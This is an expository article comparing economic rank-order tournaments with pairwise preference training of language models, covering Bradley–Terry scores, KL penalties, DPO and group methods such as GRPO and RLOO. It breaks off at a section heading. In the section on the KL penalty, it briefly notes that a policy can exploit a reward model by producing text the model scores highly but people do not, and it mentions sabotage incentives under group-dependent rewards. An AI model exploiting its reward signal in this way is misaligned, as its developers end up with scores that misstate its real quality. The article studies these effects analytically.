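# Rank-order tournaments and relative performance evaluation as models of pairwise preference feedback

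## Basic terms of pay by rank and of training by comparison

A rank-order tournament is a reward scheme in which prizes depend only on how the contestants' outputs rank, not on the margin. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, argued that companies often pay executives this way. In their account, the president's salary is less a measure of what the president produces than a prize that motivates the vice-presidents to work. Tournaments are one form of relative performance evaluation, which is any scheme that rewards an agent partly by comparison with others. A bonus for beating the branch average is another form, though its size may depend on the margin.

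Developers of language models now also rely on comparison. They have a model write several responses to the same prompt, score or compare the responses, and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the default methods in reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) for language models now score each response against the others in its batch.

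Economic theory predicts that paying people for outperforming each other removes the effect of shared luck on their pay, but also gives them reasons to sabotage rivals and take risks. It is not obvious which of these effects appear when a model trains on comparisons of its own responses, because the contestants are then samples from a single model, with no wages or careers.

### Two salespeople and one bonus

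Suppose Ana and Ben sell the same product for the same firm, and the firm pays a $2,000 bonus to whoever sells more this quarter. Ana sells 52 units and Ben sells 47, so Ana gets the bonus. She would have received the same amount for selling 48 units or 90. The $2,000 is the prize spread, the difference between the winner's and the loser's prize. *Prizes and incentives*, by Nalebuff and Stiglitz, lists bonuses of this kind among its everyday examples of pay by relative performance.

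The firm would rather pay Ana for her effort, but it cannot see her effort. Lazear and Rosen write the output of worker j as

q_j = μ_j + ε_j

where μ_j is the part the worker controls and ε_j is luck, which averages zero. (Their μ is skill that a worker builds up over a career; Nalebuff and Stiglitz use the same letter for effort.) Raising μ costs the worker C(μ), and each further step costs more than the last. The employer observes q but not how it splits into μ and ε, so 52 units may come from a hard quarter with ordinary luck or from an easy one with a windfall. If monitoring were cheap and reliable, Lazear and Rosen say, the best scheme would be a wage for effort itself. Where it is not, such a wage invites shirking, and the firm has to tie pay to something it can see.

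The firm can pay a piece rate, an amount r for every unit sold. A worker who is indifferent to risk chooses μ to maximize rμ − C(μ), and so raises output until the cost of the next unit equals r. Competition between firms for workers drives r up to the value of a unit, which makes effort efficient. The firm can also set a fixed standard, with a low payment below some sales target and a higher one above it. Or it can run a tournament, in which Ben's sales replace the target. Lazear and Rosen show that all three schemes can produce the same efficient effort when workers are indifferent to risk, provided that the firm chooses the target or the prize spread well.

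So the choice between them has to depend on the cost of measurement and on how conditions change. Ranking two outputs takes less work than measuring either, and a tournament is the better choice if rank is cheaper to observe than output. Lazear and Rosen's own illustration does not fit the example of Ana and Ben: sales are easy to count, so salespeople usually earn piece rates, whereas executives, whose output is hard to measure, compete for promotion. When a new machine makes the work easier, a firm that pays by the piece has to renegotiate the rate, which Nalebuff and Stiglitz describe as costly and contentious. A firm that pays by comparison does not have to renegotiate, because the rival's work has become easier too. For the same reason, a comparison can cancel luck that affects both workers alike.

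### Two answers to one prompt

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. In it, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The record shows that GPT-4's answer was preferred, but not by how much.

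In this example the judge could have looked up the truth, but often there is none to look up. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. He argues that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is close to Lazear and Rosen's point about measurement costs, though what is hidden differs. Ana's employer can count her sales but cannot see her effort, while a developer can read every word of a response but has no instrument that measures how good it is.

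In a round of training, the developer draws a prompt x from a large collection. The policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y, produces K responses, called the group. A judge then scores the responses or decides which is better. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network built to output scores. The training algorithm then updates the model's parameters slightly, so that responses the judge favored become more probable and the others less so. The next round begins with the updated policy. Not every method follows this loop exactly, and some work from a fixed stock of old comparisons. Unlike the pair in PRISM, the competing responses in this loop come from one policy, as if Ana competed against herself on a different day.

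### From wins to scores

Most of these methods need a way to get from "this one won" to a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and assumes

P(y1 beats y2) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Lambert derives the formula in *Reward Modeling* by assigning each item a positive strength p, letting item i beat item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j), and writing p as exp(r), where r is the item's score. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every response's score does not change the predictions.

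A single comparison, like a race result, shows only which response won, but many comparisons reveal how far apart the responses are, because a response that is far ahead loses less often. This inference assumes that preferences are consistent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula requires A to beat C even more often. Lambert points out that human preferences on complicated questions can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

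**A reward model followed by reinforcement learning.** *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard pipeline. OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They removed the last layer of a language model and trained it on rankings for about 33,000 prompts to output one score per response. Training minimized the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the logistic function in the formula above, r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l is the score of the other. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by one. The researchers then had the policy answer new prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and updated the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits the size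 of each update. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the rankings were noisy.

**The penalty for leaving the reference model.** A policy that chases such scores without restraint can find text that the reward model rates highly and people do not. Developers therefore usually maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it grows as the two models drift apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The size of β matters a great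 deal. The policy that maximizes the expression above is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely and whose scores differ by one point. At β = 1 the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.1 about 22,000 times.

Practitioners disagree on whether the penalty is necessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call it crucial because the text loses coherence without it. The recipes in *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leave it out to encourage exploration. In the mathematics stage of *Reasoning Curriculum*, the only reward is for a correct answer, so the policy has no learned reward model to exploit. This removes one of the two arguments for a penalty, but the argument that it preserves variety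 still applies.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for π* can be turned round. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

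−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The developer needs only a set of judged pairs, with no separate reward model and no new samples during training. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

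**Group methods (RLOO and GRPO)** return to live sampling and differ from PPO mainly in how they decide whether a reward is high or low. The basic policy-gradient update, REINFORCE, multiplies the direction that makes a response more likely, ∇ log π(y|x), by the response's reward. If all rewards are positive, every sampled response gets pushed upward, and the useful signal lies in small differences between the pushes. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps, and the result is called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the response being scored leaves the update unchanged on average, because the probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on every possible response therefore cancels out.

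PPO takes its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy. The group methods use the other responses. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each reward with the average of the others:

A_k = r_k − (1/(K−1)) · Σ_{j≠k} r_j

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

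A_k = (r_k − mean(r)) / std(r)

DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question, set β to 0.04, and put the penalty in the loss rather than the reward. For example, if four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, and GRPO gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the RLOO advantages ten times larger but does not change the GRPO advantages. With only two responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the margin, so the better response receives a fixed positive advantage and the worse one its negative, however narrow the gap. GRPO with K = 2 is therefore a rank-order tournament in the strict sense. Some later variants drop the division. Their advantage, r_k − mean(r), is the RLOO advantage times (K−1)/K, so the two differ only in step size. In every version, if all the responses in a group score the same,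 their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

### Three uses of comparison

The word "comparison" covers three different operations in these methods, and they do not have the same consequences for rivalry between responses.

A developer can use comparisons to fit an absolute score. The comparisons are judged beforehand, and the finished reward model takes one prompt and one response, so it gives a response the same score whether the others in its group are good or bad. If Ana's firm had studied thousands of past contests to build a sales index, and then paid her a fixed amount per point, she would be on a piece rate even though the index came from contests. DPO also uses comparisons to fit an absolute score, which is implicit in the policy.

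Comparisons can also serve directly as the reward. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a method for long written answers, responses to the same query compete and their results become their rewards, which therefore measure standing within the group rather than quality. If the reward is a response's win rate against its groupmates, the group's average stays at one half throughout training, whether or not the responses improve. Progress therefore has to be measured another way, and the evaluation in *Tournament-GRPO* relies on tests outside the training domain. Liu and colleagues describe objectives that instead match each response with one from the reference model. The whole group can improve its win rate against that opponent, so the scheme looks more like Lazear and Rosen's fixed standard, though a noisy one. Objectives built on win probabilities also don't need to assume that a single score underlies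 people's choices.

Finally, GRPO and RLOO take scores that may be absolute and make them relative by subtracting a group mean. This suits reward models because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt carries no information, and the subtraction removes it. Gao and colleagues show that if each response's reward depends on that response alone, the groupmates' rewards serve only as a baseline. Subtracting their mean then reduces noise without changing what the training maximizes on average, even though a response's advantage falls whenever a groupmate does well, as it would in a contest. This result does not cover dividing by the standard deviation, because each response's own score enters the divisor. It also fails when rewards depend on the rest of the group, as they do with a bonus for being different from one's groupmates. A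 response can then raise or lower the others' rewards, an effect known as its externality, and subtracting the mean penalizes responses that help their groupmates and favors those that hurt them.

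## The Lazear–Rosen tournament and its counterpart in preference training

Lazear and Rosen use a simple model of two workers to prove that a tournament can produce efficient effort. The model consists of effort, its cost, luck, a prize and an opponent, and each part can be checked against what happens when a language model trains on comparisons of its own responses.

### How a prize spread produces effort

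Ana and Ben each produce q = μ + ε, with the luck ε drawn independently for each of them from the same distribution. The winner gets W1 and the loser gets W2. Ana wins if μ_A − μ_B is larger than ε_B − ε_A, the difference in luck. If G is the cumulative distribution of that difference and g is its density, Ana wins with probability

P = G(μ_A − μ_B)

and, if she is indifferent to risk, she chooses her effort to maximize

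W2 + P · (W1 − W2) − C(μ_A)

She can count on W2 whatever happens. Effort only buys her a better chance at the spread, and one more unit of it raises that chance by g(μ_A − μ_B). She therefore adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

C′(μ_A) = (W1 − W2) · g(μ_A − μ_B)

Ben solves the same problem. Each treats the other's effort as fixed, which Lazear and Rosen defend on the ground that workers commit themselves before they know whom they will face. With equal costs the two choose equal effort, so the gap between them is zero and

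C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) · g(0)

This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither worker can gain by changing effort alone. Each wins half the time, and luck alone decides who gets the prize. Ana still has a reason to work hard, because her chance of winning would fall below one half if she worked less and Ben did not. It would fall at the rate g(0), which measures how often the two outputs are so close that a little more effort would change the winner. If both agreed to reduce their effort by the same amount, their chances would stay even and both would be better off. Lazear and Rosen rule out such an agreement by assuming that contestants do not collude.

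The firm still has to decide how wide the spread should be. If a unit sells for V, competition for workers forces the firm to pay out all it takes in, so the average prize (W1 + W2)/2 equals Vμ. A worker then nets Vμ − C(μ) on average, which is largest where C′(μ) = V. A firm with too wide a spread gets more output, but the extra effort costs its workers more than the extra output earns them, and a competitor with a narrower spread can hire them away. The spread that survives is

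W1 − W2 = V / g(0)

The resulting effort is the same as under a piece rate of V or a well-chosen fixed standard. Average pay is Vμ under all three schemes, so risk-neutral workers have no reason to prefer one. In their 1979 working paper, Lazear and Rosen extend the result to any number of contestants.

### A worked example

Let C(μ) = μ²/2, let each unit be worth 10, and let luck be normal with a standard deviation of 5. The marginal cost of effort is then μ, so the efficient effort is 10. The difference between two independent draws of luck has a standard deviation of 5√2, and its density at zero is

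g(0) = 1/(2 · 5 · √π) = 0.0564

The spread is 10/0.0564, or about 177. The prizes must average 100, so they are about 189 and 11. Each worker bears an effort cost of 50 and nets 50 on average. Lazear and Rosen describe such prizes as a bet in which each worker receives the expected value of the output, here 100, and stakes about 89 on winning.

A piece rate and a fixed standard also produce an effort of 10, with less variable pay than the tournament. Under a piece rate of 10, pay averages 100 with a standard deviation of 50. Under a fixed standard of 10 units, the firm pays about 163 to a worker who passes and 37 to one who fails. The standard deviation of pay is then 63, compared with 89 in the tournament. The gap between the two payments can be smaller than in the tournament because a fixed standard, unlike a rival's output, doesn't vary with luck, so each unit of effort changes the worker's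 chance of success by more.

Lazear and Rosen found no general rule for whether risk-averse workers prefer tournaments or piece rates. In one of their calculations, with each unit of output worth 1, a worker with an outside income of 100 prefers the tournament until the variance of luck reaches about 3, while a worker with an outside income of 25 prefers it only when the variance is below 0.2. The calculation leaves out common shocks, which favor the tournament.

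More luck does not reduce effort if the firm widens the prize spread enough. Doubling the standard deviation to 10 halves g(0), so the firm must double the spread to about 354 to keep effort at 10. The prizes then become 277 and −77, which means the loser must pay the firm 77, and few firms could collect that. If the firm keeps the spread at 177 instead, effort falls to 5.

### Too little luck, and unequal workers

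The equilibrium also fails if there is too little luck. If the standard deviation is 1 instead of 5, g(0) is 0.282, the spread is 35, and the prizes are about 118 and 82. Ana still nets 50 on average if she and Ben both choose an effort of 10, but if she makes no effort, she almost certainly loses and keeps the full 82. Ben can then win with a fraction of his former effort, which gives Ana a reason to outdo him. At any pair of fixed effort levels, at least one worker would want to change, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomizing. In this example, the equilibrium disappears once the standard deviation falls below about 2.9.

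In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) show that a pure-strategy equilibrium is guaranteed if marginal cost rises fast enough relative to the height and steepness of the density of luck. They note that with too little luck, effort falls because some contestants drop out.

**Unequal ability** weakens incentives for both sides. Suppose effort costs Ben twice as much as it costs Ana, so his efficient effort is 5 and hers is 10. At those levels, Ana wins 76% of the time. Close finishes are rarer than between equals, since the density is 0.044 at a gap of 5 and 0.056 at zero. An extra unit of effort therefore changes the odds less, and the firm has to widen the spread to about 228 to keep both at their efficient levels.

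If the firm knows which worker is stronger, it can handicap the contest by adding a few units to Ben's output before comparing. Adding the full 5 units makes the contest even and brings the spread back to 177. Lazear and Rosen find, however, that competition between firms leads to a handicap of about half the gap. With the full handicap, Ana would win only half the time while producing two thirds of the output, and she would do better competing against workers of her own ability. With 2.5 units, she wins 64% of the time, and both workers expect to earn roughly what they would against workers of their own ability. A firm can get the same result without a handicap by offering the weaker worker better prizes.

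If the firm cannot tell stronger workers from weaker ones, the weaker ones try to enter the stronger ones' contests. Ben nets 25 on average in a tournament among his equals. He nets about 29 with the same effort in a tournament designed for workers like Ana, because the prizes there reflect their higher output. Lazear and Rosen conclude that prizes alone will not sort workers efficiently and that firms need credentials or past results to decide who may compete. A piece rate avoids this problem because each worker's pay depends only on that worker's output.

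### From luck to the Bradley–Terry formula

Lazear and Rosen leave the shape of luck open. One shape leads to the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Suppose that each worker's luck follows a Gumbel distribution with scale s, which means that

Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/s))

Write d for μ_A − μ_B. Ana wins if ε_B is less than d + ε_A. For a given value of ε_A, this has probability exp(−t · exp(−d/s)), where t stands for exp(−ε_A/s). If ε_A is Gumbel, then t follows the standard exponential distribution, with density exp(−t). Averaging over t gives

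P = ∫ exp(−t) · exp(−t · exp(−d/s)) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−d/s))

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the logistic function. With s = 1 and scores in place of effort, it is the Bradley–Terry model. (The Gumbel distribution has a mean above zero, but the mean cancels in the difference.) The slope of the logistic curve at zero is 1/(4s), so g(0) = 1/(4s) and the condition for effort becomes

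C′(μ) = (W1 − W2)/(4s)

The same formula appears in the Tullock contest, where a contestant's chance of winning is their effort raised to some power, divided by the sum of all contestants' efforts raised to that power. Taking logarithms of effort turns this into the Gumbel case. Drugov and Ryvkin note that the exponent, which economists call the discriminatory power of the contest, is the inverse of the noise scale. A reward model fixes this scale at one, so the fitted scores move closer together when judges are more erratic.

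Effort depends on the shape of the luck distribution as well as its variance. Gumbel luck with a standard deviation of 5 has s = 3.9 and g(0) = 0.064, so the firm in the worked example would need a spread of 156 instead of 177. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two distributions of luck on the interval from −1 to 1. One has a density that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the ends, while the other has a density that is zero in the middle and peaks at the ends, giving it three times the variance. Both produce the same effort in a winner-take-all contest between two or three players, because two draws are equally likely to land close together under either distribution. With four or more players, the distribution with the lower variance produces less effort. They prove that one noise distribution produces less effort than another in every tournament, whatever the prizes and the number of players,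 if and only if every pair of its quantiles is at least as far apart and some pairs are further apart.

### Matching the parts to training

In the logistic formula, a response's score takes the place of a worker's effort, but training changes the policy rather than the response.

| Part | In the tournament | In training on comparisons | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Two workers who choose separately | Responses from one policy | One set of parameters produces both sides |
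| Effort | A choice made before the contest | A shift of probability toward better responses | The shift comes after the comparison |
| Luck | Chance in measured output | Errors by the judge, and chance in which response the policy samples | The policy learns from differences between samples |
| Cost | The burden of effort | The KL penalty, if there is one | The developer sets the penalty and may drop it |
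| Prize spread | W1 − W2 | The gap between the winner's and loser's advantages, times the step size | Without a penalty it affects speed more than the final result |
| Opponent | Another worker | A groupmate, an older policy or the reference model | A groupmate improves whenever the policy does |
| Participation | Expected pay must cover the cost of effort | None | A policy cannot decline to train |
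| Attitude to risk | Indifferent or averse | None | Noise still disturbs the updates |

**Cost.** A worker stops adding effort because effort becomes expensive. A policy bears no such burden. The nearest thing is the KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the policy that balances this penalty against its win rate:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w(y)/β)

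where w(y) is the response's win rate against the chosen opponent. This has the same form as the solution for scores, but with a win rate in place of the score, and the change makes a large difference to how far the policy moves. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with scores one point apart, and let the opponent draw from the same two. The better response beats the worse one 73% of the time and ties with itself at 50%. Whichever response the opponent draws, the better one's chance of winning is 23 percentage points higher. At β = 0.1 the better response ends up 10 times as likely as the other, compared with 22,000 times when the policy maximizes the score itself. Even if it always won, it would end up only about 150 times as likely, because a win pays the same whatever the margin.

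If the developer leaves out the penalty, the objective has no term corresponding to C(μ), so the policy never reaches a point where further improvement stops being worthwhile. A larger gap between the winner's and loser's advantages then mostly makes the policy move faster.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the spread between the prizes determines effort, while their level affects only whether a worker enters. In preference training, the reward is a number that scales an update, and the policy neither receives nor spends it. The policy also cannot stay out, so the level of the rewards has no role. A developer can therefore subtract a baseline from every reward, which gives losing responses a negative reward. A firm would struggle to recruit workers for a tournament in which the loser had to pay.

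A risk-neutral worker does not mind noisy pay as long as the average is right. A learner has no attitude to risk, but noise still harms it because the noise enters each update. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a study of reinforcement learning from comparisons alone, Yu (2026) considers a judge who reverses the correct verdict with a fixed probability ε, independently each time (ε is an error rate here, not luck in output). This multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, so a judge who is wrong a quarter of the time halves the signal. A firm can respond to more luck by widening the prize spread, but a developer who enlarges the step size multiplies the errors along with the signal, and does better to collect more comparisons and average the errors out.

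### Win rate against oneself

A policy's win rate against itself is always one half because, for any two responses A and B, drawing A first and B second is exactly as likely as the reverse, and one side's win is the other's loss. If a developer tried to maximize this win rate directly while updating both sides together, the gradient would therefore be zero everywhere. Similarly, if Ana and Ben both raise their effort by one unit in the tournament, their odds do not change.

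Training avoids the problem by holding the opponent fixed during each update. Yu proves that when each response's advantage is its average result against the other responses in its group, the expected update is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. Ana makes the same mathematical assumption when she takes Ben's effort as given. After the update, the improved policy again generates both responses in each comparison, and the win rate returns to one half.

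Gao and colleagues describe this kind of training as self-play with shared parameters. They also point out a side effect of adding a within-group win rate to an ordinary score. In a group of K, GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the win rate K/(K−1) times its intended weight relative to the score, which is twice the intended weight in a group of two. This happens even though win rates cannot raise the group's average reward. Sabotage may be a concern with other rewards that depend on the group.

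**Foresight and sampling.** Ana knows how effort would change her odds without having to try it. A policy finds out which direction is better only by producing responses that differ in quality and seeing which of them win. Suppose that it can give two answers to a prompt, that the good one always beats the bad one, and that it gives the good one with probability p. In Yu's idealized model, which treats the probabilities of the answers as freely adjustable and follows the average update, p grows at the rate

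2p²(1 − p)²

The good answer's probability grows fastest when the two answers are equally common. At 1%, it grows more than 600 times more slowly than at 50%, because the policy rarely samples a pair that contains the good answer. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt may improve its answers to another. This formula does not include that effect.

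More generally, Yu shows that if each answer has a fixed quality, the average update is zero exactly when all the answers the policy can give are equally good, even if they are all bad. Such a policy is unstable, because a better answer will gain probability once the policy has some chance of producing it. In a random search over 200,000 cases, Yu found that the probability of the best answers could fall temporarily in 3.2% of them. This can happen when a second-best answer is already very common and keeps beating the weaker ones.

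Zhang and Ranganath obtain a similar result for a simpler method, which samples pairs from the model and trains it to imitate the winners. If the training reaches its target exactly, the new model's win rate against the old one is

1/2 + 2 · Var(w)

where w is a response's average win rate under the old model, and the variance is taken over the old model's responses and then averaged over prompts. In the example with two answers, the new model wins 62.5% of the time if the good answer started at 50%, 54.5% if it started at 10%, and only 50.5% if it started at 1%.

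Ana's incentive in the worked example is strongest when she and Ben are equally good, but in preference training, a policy whose responses are equally good has nothing to learn from comparing them. The policy's problem comes from learning from samples, so it also occurs with absolute scores.

The role of luck also differs. A tournament breaks down when luck nearly disappears, because a worker can then gain by giving up and saving the effort. A policy has no effort to save, so it lacks this reason to give up, and Yu's stability results assume a judge who makes no errors. When outcomes are random, though, the action that wins more often may have the lower average. In Yu's example, one action always yields 0, while the other yields 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favors it, although its average is −1.1. Lazear and Rosen's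 workers face no such choice, because they control only the average of their output, not its spread.

If a developer matches the policy against a fixed reference model, the contest becomes unequal as the policy improves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in score raises the policy's chance of winning, P, in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 in an even match but only about 0.05 when the policy already wins 95% of the time. Two of the policy's responses then differ little in their chances of beating the reference model, even if one is clearly better. Using a frozen copy of the current policy as the opponent keeps the contest close to even, much as a handicap does between unequal contestants.

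### Preference learning as a game

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate is more than a convenient reward. They set two conditions for any measure of a model that is justified by preference data alone. If there is one prompt and one response on each side, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response, and if there are many, it must weight prompts, responses and opposing responses by how often they occur. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, though each preference probability may first be transformed by an increasing function. Developers who can also check answers against the truth have other measures available, so the result does not limit them to win rates. A high win rate shows only that judges prefer the model to its opponent, which may itself be poor.

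If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the standard pipeline maximizes a win rate, because the expected score it maximizes equals, up to a constant, a win rate with the log-odds as its stretching function. DPO does not maximize a win rate, and its loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. For example, the policy may learn to rank the stored pairs correctly while shifting probability to bad responses that appear in none of them.

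Zhang and Ranganath also tested whether maximizing the win rate works in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two preference datasets, varying the stretching function, the size of the penalty and the way of estimating preferences. The results were erratic, and 19 of the 72 combinations they report ended with a win rate below 50% against the starting model. Even using a perfect copy of the judge did not reliably help. How well training minimized its loss predicted the final win rate better than any of these choices. Lazear and Rosen assume that a worker finds the best effort for given prizes, but the main difficulty in these experiments was optimizing the model for its objective.

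Under the Bradley–Terry model, and without a penalty, the same policy maximizes the win rate against every opponent, so a developer can choose the opponent for convenience. Lazear and Rosen's tournament is similar because output alone decides every contest. If preferences are cyclic, however, the best policy depends on the opponent.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how often this happens. They show that a reward model can represent what the majority prefers unless those preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. They also prove that if at least three people rank the responses independently and at random, a cycle very quickly becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This probably overstates how common cycles are, because people's rankings of real answers are unlikely to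 be that random. Most people put a correct and clear answer above a confused one.

A cycle leaves no single best response, but the game between two policies still has an equilibrium. Suppose the first of three responses beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. A policy that always gives the first response loses to one that always gives the third. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent that draws from these three, so no such opponent can beat it. Google DeepMind's researchers used this idea to build Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which two policies each try to produce the response that the judge prefers. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution mixes several responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. The policy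 randomizes here because there is no single best response, whereas Ana and Ben would randomize only if there were too little luck.

Methods for finding this equilibrium differ mainly in the opponent the policy trains against. Some use the current policy, others a blend of the current policy and the reference model, and others a running average of past versions. Liu, Long and colleagues propose an opponent that stays close to the reference model but favors the responses that the current policy finds hardest to beat. They used it to train Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 2,048 prompts and reached a win rate of 60.55% against the starting model. This win rate does not show how close the policy came to equilibrium.

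These games score one response at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to long sequences of actions. In its Markov decision contest, an agent moves through states by choosing actions, and a function M gives how strongly a user prefers one state-action pair to another. Swapping the pairs reverses the sign of M. A policy solves the contest if no other policy does better against it on long-run average. The contest is a form of relative performance evaluation, but it need not be a rank-order tournament, because M can record how strong a preference is.

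Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, provided every fixed way of acting eventually settles into one set of recurring states, an agent can solve the contest without remembering its history, using only a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in the current state. The exact solution is also much easier to compute than the number of possible rules suggests. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million rules that always take the same action in a given state, but their linear program has 51 variables.

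Hedged Policy Iteration is an algorithm for larger problems. In each round, the opponent is again the current policy. The algorithm compares what the policy does with a sample of what it does elsewhere, and makes the actions that lead to favorable comparisons more likely. The successive policies may not converge, so the algorithm returns one whose long-run behavior matches their average. The theoretical guarantee tightens with the square root of the number of rounds.

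Colaço Carr and colleagues compared the algorithm with an earlier self-play method on 13 simulated robot-control tasks. In 12 of them, the algorithm's confidence interval for learning efficiency was higher than the earlier method's or overlapped with it, which is a lenient test because it counts overlaps. Eleven of the tasks defined M as a difference between ordinary rewards, so only two tested the circular preferences that make a game necessary, and none involved a language model.

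## How comparison removes shared noise, and when it adds noise

In the examples so far, luck struck Ana and Ben independently. Some luck strikes both of them, such as a recession in their sales region. With a common shock of this kind, Ana's output becomes

q_A = μ_A + η + ε_A

where η is the common shock and ε_A is her idiosyncratic noise, the luck that affects her alone. Ben's output contains the same η and his own ε_B. If the firm pays Ana for the difference between the two outputs, η drops out but ε_B comes in. Her pay becomes less noisy only if the shock varies more than Ben's own luck does.

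### A rival as a random standard

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, worked out when this exchange is worthwhile. In their model, a risk-neutral firm employs identical risk-averse workers and sees only each worker's output. The firm can hold a tournament or offer individual contracts, in which a worker's pay depends only on that worker's output, but in any way the firm chooses. A worker in a tournament in effect faces a random standard, the rival's output. This helps if the standard rises and falls with the worker's own luck, but otherwise it only adds noise.

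Without a common shock, the best individual contract beats the best tournament. The proof shows how to turn any tournament into a cheaper individual contract. Suppose an output of 50 would win half the time, the prizes are $144 and $64, and workers value money at its square root. The prizes are then worth 12 and 8 to a worker, so an output of 50 brings an average of 10. A certain payment of $100 is also worth 10, and it costs the firm $4 less than the average prize. If the firm replaces the gamble with an equally valued certain payment at every level of output, it pays less and the workers have the same reason to work.

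Lazear and Rosen calculated that some risk-averse workers preferred a tournament even without a common shock. This is consistent with Green and Stokey's result because Lazear and Rosen compared the tournament with a piece rate, which has to be a straight line, whereas Green and Stokey allow individual contracts of any shape. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also find that a contest between two workers with independent luck can beat the best linear scheme.

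A tournament does better than individual contracts if the common shock is diffuse enough. In the earlier worked example, each worker's luck has a standard deviation of 5. If we add a common shock with a standard deviation of 100, one more unit of effort raises the chance of passing a fixed standard by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for the chance of winning the tournament. To keep effort at 10, the firm would need a gap of about 2,500 between the pay for passing and the pay for failing, compared with a prize gap of 177 in the tournament. Workers who dislike risk would accept such a gamble only for a much higher average wage. In Green and Stokey's model, no payment can raise a worker's utility above a fixed ceiling, so as the common shock becomes more diffuse, the best individual contract eventually becomes a flat wage that produces no effort.

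A shock that adds the same amount to every worker's output does not change their order, so the tournament does not change either. The firm therefore doesn't need to know how large the shocks tend to be, and a worker who hears that the region is about to boom has no reason to work less.

With many workers, a tournament can come arbitrarily close to the best contract a firm could write if it observed the shock η directly. This is because rank in a large group precisely measures output net of the shock. For example, if luck is normally distributed and 1,000 salespeople all work equally hard, someone who outsells 841 of the others had personal luck about one standard deviation above average, regardless of regional conditions. The firm can therefore choose a prize for each rank to imitate any contract it would have written had it known η.

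In a large contest, a prize for only the winner can fail to motivate workers. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that a worker who gives up loses only a tiny chance of winning and saves all the effort. A penalty for coming last avoids this problem, because a worker who gives up will almost certainly come last.

### How much of a rival's output to subtract

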